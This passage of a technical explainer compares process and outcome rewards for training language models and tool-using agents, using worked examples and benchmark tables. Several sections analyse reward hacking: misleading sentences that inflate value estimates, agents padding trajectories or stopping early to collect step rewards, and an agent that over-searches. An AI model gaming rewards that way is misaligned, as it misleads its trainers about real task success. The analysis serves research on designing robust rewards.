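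But the total depends on the best point of the solution, not the end. If the model stops after the second step and gives a wrong answer, it keeps the 0.34 it earned. Wang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a mathematically invalid step can earn credit if it makes the reference answer more likely, and that long solutions have more chances to reach a new high by chance. They prove the telescoping property but, unlike the PRIME and CRM teams, don't claim that their full method leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

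A separate outcome reward therefore matters here. The full method gives it a weight of 1 and the process reward a weight of 0.01, and adds a little fine-tuning on correct solutions. These are average accuracies for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on four text benchmarks:

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1% |
| Outcome reward | 63.9% |
| Likelihood of the answer after the whole solution | 60.5% |
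| Stepwise likelihood reward, no outcome reward | 63.0% |
| Full method | 65.1% |

The stepwise reward alone did slightly worse than the outcome reward. Combining them did better, though the 1.2-point gain comes from a single run of each. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 2.7 points. Measuring the likelihoods made training about 7% slower.

The default version adds up the step rewards, normalises the total within the group and applies the same advantage to all of the reasoning, so despite the name, each step doesn't get its own credit. A variant that distributed the credit among steps averaged 64.4%, against 64.9% for the matching version that didn't. The difference is too small to rank them, but it provides no evidence that finer credit assignment produced the gain.

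### When the value estimates are wrong

Suppose a confident but empty sentence raises the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The next step brings the estimate back to 0.5, and the final answer is wrong. How much credit the sentence gets depends on how the method uses the estimates:

| Rule | Credit for the empty sentence |
|---|---|
| Add up the values from this step on | 0.9 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.4 |
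| Add up the changes, ending with the verified outcome | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Count only the step's own change | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Count the best value reached | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |

Only the second rule removes the benefit of the trick, because the false rise and the later fall cancel. Progress rewards follow the third rule, which penalizes the next step but still rewards the sentence that misled the estimator. The likelihood reward works like the fourth rule, using logarithms. Both methods rely on the outcome reward to counteract the mistake, and whether it does depends on the weights.

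A trick that keeps the estimate at 0.9 until the end also defeats the second rule if a model supplies the last value, because the changes then add up to +0.4 for a wrong solution. CRM without a verifier is exposed to this throughout training. PRIME is better protected because the same error earns reward only until the verifier's labels have corrected the reward model. PRIME could still be vulnerable to a model that finds new tricks faster than the reward model learns to recognise them.

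Even with accurate values, step rewards can fail to penalize flawed reasoning. A false positive ends with a value of 1, so its step rewards add up to the same total as those of a sound solution. With a capable prover, an error may also receive no penalty, because the prover can correct it and still reach the right answer.

Sampled values also give no signal on problems that neither the model nor the prover ever solves, and PRIME's filter would normally drop these problems. CRM and the likelihood reward can still rank the failed attempts, but there is no correct solution from the model to check that ranking against.

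## Tool-using agents: process rewards over long tasks

An agent works through a series of actions, such as searches, database queries or file edits, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Success is rarer on longer tasks. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each step right completes ten steps without an error 60% of the time, but 60 steps only 5% of the time. On the 60-step task, about 69% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how a single reward at the end becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

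In other ways, process rewards suit agents better than they suit written solutions. Each action ends with a result, so developers don't need a heuristic to divide the trajectory into steps. A program can also check some steps by their effects, for example by running a test again.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the outcome reward to a PRM's score at every turn. It argues that outcome-only rewards leave most turns without any training signal. GRPO does give every turn a signal from the outcome, but it gives a useful search and a pointless one in the same trajectory equal credit.

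### Checks that don't need the right answer

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, replaced the PRM with programs that check parts of a trajectory:

| Task | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| Questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages | Whether a quoted sentence is in the cited page, and whether it fits the next search or the answer |
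| Programming | Whether rerunning the recorded tests gives the recorded results |
| Mathematics with images | Whether image crops match the original, and whether the answer matches the agent's stated claim |
| Written mathematics | Whether the numerical equations are true |

These checks need neither a judge nor the correct answer, but they are narrow. An agent that names the wrong film can still pass every check if it quotes a real sentence that mentions that film.

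Let p_t be the process reward for step t. The scores can't be negative, and their total over a trajectory, P, is at most 1. Let E be the outcome reward and w the weight on it (in the Stanford experiment, w was the weight on the process reward). The reward for step t is

r_t = (1 − w) × p_t, plus w × E if t is the last step.

Over the whole trajectory, this adds up to

R = w × E + (1 − w) × P.

For the first 50 of 500 updates, w is 1, so only the outcome counts. After that, the training code draws a new w at random between 0 and 1 for each prompt group, and all four trajectories in the group share it. An agent that runs out of steps without submitting an answer gets E = 0 but keeps its verified process reward.

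With the random weight, a failure can outrank a success. If the failure's process score is higher by g, this happens whenever w is below g / (1 + g). For a gap of 0.5, that is a third of groups. It could never happen with a fixed weight of 0.5, because the gap would have to exceed 1. Xu and colleagues don't compare the random weight with a fixed one, so it's unclear what the randomness adds.

### When every trajectory has the same outcome

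Suppose all four trajectories fail, or all four succeed. The term w × E is then the same for each of them and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. If S_i is the process reward that trajectory i collects from the current step onwards, its advantage is

A_i = (S_i − mean of S) / (standard deviation of S + ε / (1 − w)),

where ε is a tiny constant. The weight has almost no effect either, because 1 − w multiplies both the differences and their standard deviation. Process reward alone therefore separates the trajectories.

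Four failed attempts with process totals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get first-step advantages of −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22, whether w is 0.1 or 0.9. As with the judge's scores in ReCode, much smaller differences would produce the same advantages. The formula reinforces the failed attempts with the highest process totals just as strongly as it does the correct ones, although Xu and colleagues present it mainly as a way to refine correct solutions.

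Their code also compares trajectories at each step, using only those that reached it. If only one trajectory reaches a step, the code sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the advantage equals the remaining reward, which is never negative. An agent that continues after the others have stopped gets no penalty for the extra steps, and it earns credit if they pass their checks. The experiments allowed only three to five steps, which left little room to exploit this, but it could matter in longer tasks.

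### Results with and without the checks

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B separately for each type of task. The baselines were outcome-only GRPO and, for the smaller model, GRPO with process scores from a language-model judge:

| Benchmark | 4B, outcome only | 4B, with judge | 4B, with checks | 9B, outcome only | 9B, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions) | 57.7% | 58.3% | 60.2% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
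| LiveCodeBench | 48.0% | 48.7% | 49.6% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| MATH-Vision | 33.2% | 35.2% | 34.5% | 37.0% | 38.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 52.5% | 53.3% | 55.8% | 56.7% | 58.3% |
| Average | 45.0% | 46.4% | 48.0% | 51.4% | 53.7% |

HotpotQA gives the best evidence because its validation set has 7,405 questions. The smaller model leads there by about 2.5 points, or roughly three standard errors. PPO gained a similar 2.5 points from the same checks. The two AIME sets supply about two-thirds of the smaller model's average gain, but on AIME 2025 the difference is two problems. The paper lists only one random seed, so these figures don't account for variation between training runs.

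An ablation on HotpotQA replaced the checks with a more accurate process reward, which compared the agent's evidence with the dataset's annotated supporting facts:

| Reward, 4B model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 46.8% |
| Process only | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Both | 61.4% |

Process rewards alone achieved almost nothing. This reward didn't use a judge, so the agent can't have failed by exploiting a judge's mistakes. It may have learned to find the right evidence without learning to turn it into an answer, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often it finished, so we can't tell.

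Process-only training can work for agents, though. *DRACO* (2026) trained tool-using agents without an outcome signal and improved task completion by 15.9 points on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps. It matched or exceeded a baseline trained with a verifier on the same budget. A judge scored each attempt against criteria written for that task. This may explain the difference from HotpotQA, since such criteria can cover most of what a task requires, while matching evidence is only part of answering a question. *DRACO* then divided each trajectory's advantage among its steps without changing the total or its sign, so steps that were judged good couldn't make a poor attempt count as a good one overall.

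The plug-and-play experiments show no sign of exploitation, but they didn't test for it. They don't report the share of unfinished trajectories or track process reward alongside accuracy during training, and they include no version that withholds process reward from failed trajectories. The results favour mixing process and outcome rewards over outcome-only training on short tasks, but they don't show whether unfinished trajectories should keep their process reward.

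### Nine good steps and a failed tenth

Consider a task with ten steps, where the tenth delivers the result. An agent could fail at the tenth step, stop after nine, or keep repeating safe actions until it has passed 20 checks. The averages below cover only the steps the agent took, which resembles Xu and colleagues' practice of leaving out steps that have nothing to check:

| Rule | Completes all ten | Fails the tenth | Stops after nine | Repeats safe steps |
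|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Process only, averaged | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mix of outcome and average | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outcome plus 1 for each passed step | 11 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Hard gate, equal weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome minus 0.1 for each repeated step | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

With the equal mix, an agent that tries the tenth step and fails earns less than one that doesn't try it. Trying raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than 9% of the time. If the outcome's weight is 0.1, as it can be in some of Xu and colleagues' groups, that threshold rises to 47%. Dividing by the ten steps the task requires, instead of the steps taken, would remove this incentive to stop early, but for most real tasks nobody knows the required number in advance.

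Adding up the step scores is worse. An agent then earns almost twice as much by repeating safe actions as by finishing the task.

The hard gate prevents all of this but, as usual, provides no training signal when every attempt fails. Suppose four failed attempts complete nine, five, three and one of the ten steps, and the process reward is averaged over all ten. Mixing gives them advantages of +1.32, +0.15, −0.44 and −1.02, so training reinforces the attempt that got furthest. This is useful early in training. But if the agent still can't do the tenth step after it has mastered the other nine, mixing mostly rewards it for doing those nine neatly.

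Each step's reward could be the change in the estimated chance of success, with the verified outcome as the last value. Every failure would then get the same total reward, but if the estimates are accurate, most of the penalty would fall on the tenth step.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) discourages padding by penalising an agent for running the same command three times in a row, for scripts that only print fixed text, and for intermediate turns without an action. These rules never add reward, so the agent can't increase its reward by satisfying them repeatedly. They also don't penalise an honest failure at the tenth step, so it doesn't score lower than giving up.

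### Agents that search too little or too much

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) directly compared outcome-only, mixed and gated rewards in *OpenReward*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge which of two long answers was better, using search tools for Wikipedia, research papers and medical literature. The model received an outcome reward of 1 for the right verdict and a process reward for choosing suitable tools.

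- **Outcome only:** the model searched less, guessed more and became noticeably less accurate.
- **Mixed:** it searched excessively, both in training and in testing. Hu and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the reward for tool use after a wrong verdict.
- **Gated:** it received the tool reward only with a correct verdict, and avoided both problems.

The gated model averaged 91.3% on three test sets made the same way as its training data. Doubling the weight on tool use made no significant difference. Hu and colleagues give no accuracy for the outcome-only or mixed versions, so the comparison shows how the agents behaved but not how the gate affected accuracy.

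A gate also suits this task unusually well. There are only two possible verdicts, so guessing is right half the time, and at that rate only about 3% of groups of five would be all wrong. A gate would remove far more training signal from a software-repair agent that rarely succeeds, because many more of its groups would be all wrong.

The video-editing experiment tested longer tasks, and there an agent trained with a fixed process weight did collect step rewards without finishing. But process rewards helped most on the longest of its four task types, Fine Cut, which involves adding sound and transitions to a rough edit. Attempts at it averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reports these scores out of 1:

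| Training | Fine Cut | All four task types |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.239 | not compared here |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.293 | 0.447 |

On the three shorter task types, the fixed weight did worse than the outcome reward alone. This fits the idea that process rewards matter more when dozens of decisions share a single outcome reward. But the Fine Cut test has only 26 tasks, and its outcome score comes entirely from a Gemini model. A different Gemini model supplied the process scores, so some of the gain could reflect biases the two models share.

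### Database queries that run at every step

*Reward-SQL* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025; published in a peer-reviewed database journal in 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions by writing database queries. The model breaks a query into small parts, runs each one and reads the result before writing the next. A frozen PRM also receives the results. It learned from sampled continuations, much as Math-Shepherd's PRM did.

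A query that runs isn't necessarily useful. Out of 500 sampled trajectories, 184 contained redundant steps, such as joining the same tables twice. The researchers found that the model was slightly less certain of its wording in these trajectories, so they gave more weight to steps where it was more certain. If m_k is the weighted average of the PRM scores up to step k, a step's total reward is

outcome + m_k added up over this step and all later ones.

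The outcome is 1 if the final query returns the same data as the reference query, and 0 otherwise. Every trajectory receives the process reward, even if its final query is wrong.

Because the scores are positive, this sum has the padding problem from the ten-step example. Even so, Zhang, Fan and colleagues report stable training. Their example solutions averaged only 3.3 steps, and fine-tuning on these may have kept the model's own solutions short. The researchers don't report how the number of steps changed during reinforcement learning.

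They compared the mixed reward with the outcome alone in two places, using BIRD, a benchmark with 1,534 development questions:

| Training | Stability test | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | not given | 63.2% |
| Outcome only | 59.6% | 62.6% |
| Outcome plus process | 61.8% | 66.0% |

The two sets of figures differ by three to four points for what appears to be the same training, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both favour the mixed reward, by about 1.2 standard errors in the stability test and 2.0 in the ablation. Training with the mixed reward also converged in about 250 steps instead of 350. But the model performed slightly worse after outcome-only training than after fine-tuning, which suggests that the outcome-only baseline was weak. The experiment didn't include a gated version, so it supports adding process scores but doesn't show that failed queries should receive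 them.

### How far success-only rewards can go

Long tasks don't always need denser rewards. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan trips with tools for finding flights, hotels and other information. The successful examples they used for fine-tuning averaged 9.2 tool calls. A plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement, such as staying within budget and using only places the agent found.

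They compared a reward for complete success with a dense reward for each requirement met, and with a curriculum that started dense and ended with success only. The dense reward scores the finished plan, not the individual steps, so it is partial credit for the outcome. These are success rates on 1,000 test tasks:

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Success only | Dense | Dense, then success only |
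|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

Wu, Sun and colleagues conclude that small models need a curriculum and larger ones do better with the dense reward. The claim about small models is shaky, because the differences on the two smaller models are within about 1.5 standard errors. The success-only reward's strong performance stands out more. At a success rate of 6.9%, about 56% of groups of eight would be all wrong, yet the smallest model still improved nearly fivefold.

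Fine-tuning the models first on 1,198 successful examples made that possible. Before fine-tuning, all three succeeded on at most 0.1% of tasks, so they would have learned almost nothing from a success-only reward. Afterward, they had enough successes to learn from.

The dense reward also hurt performance outside travel planning. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9% on seven question-answering benchmarks before either kind of training, 38.7% after success-only training, and 36.7% after dense training.
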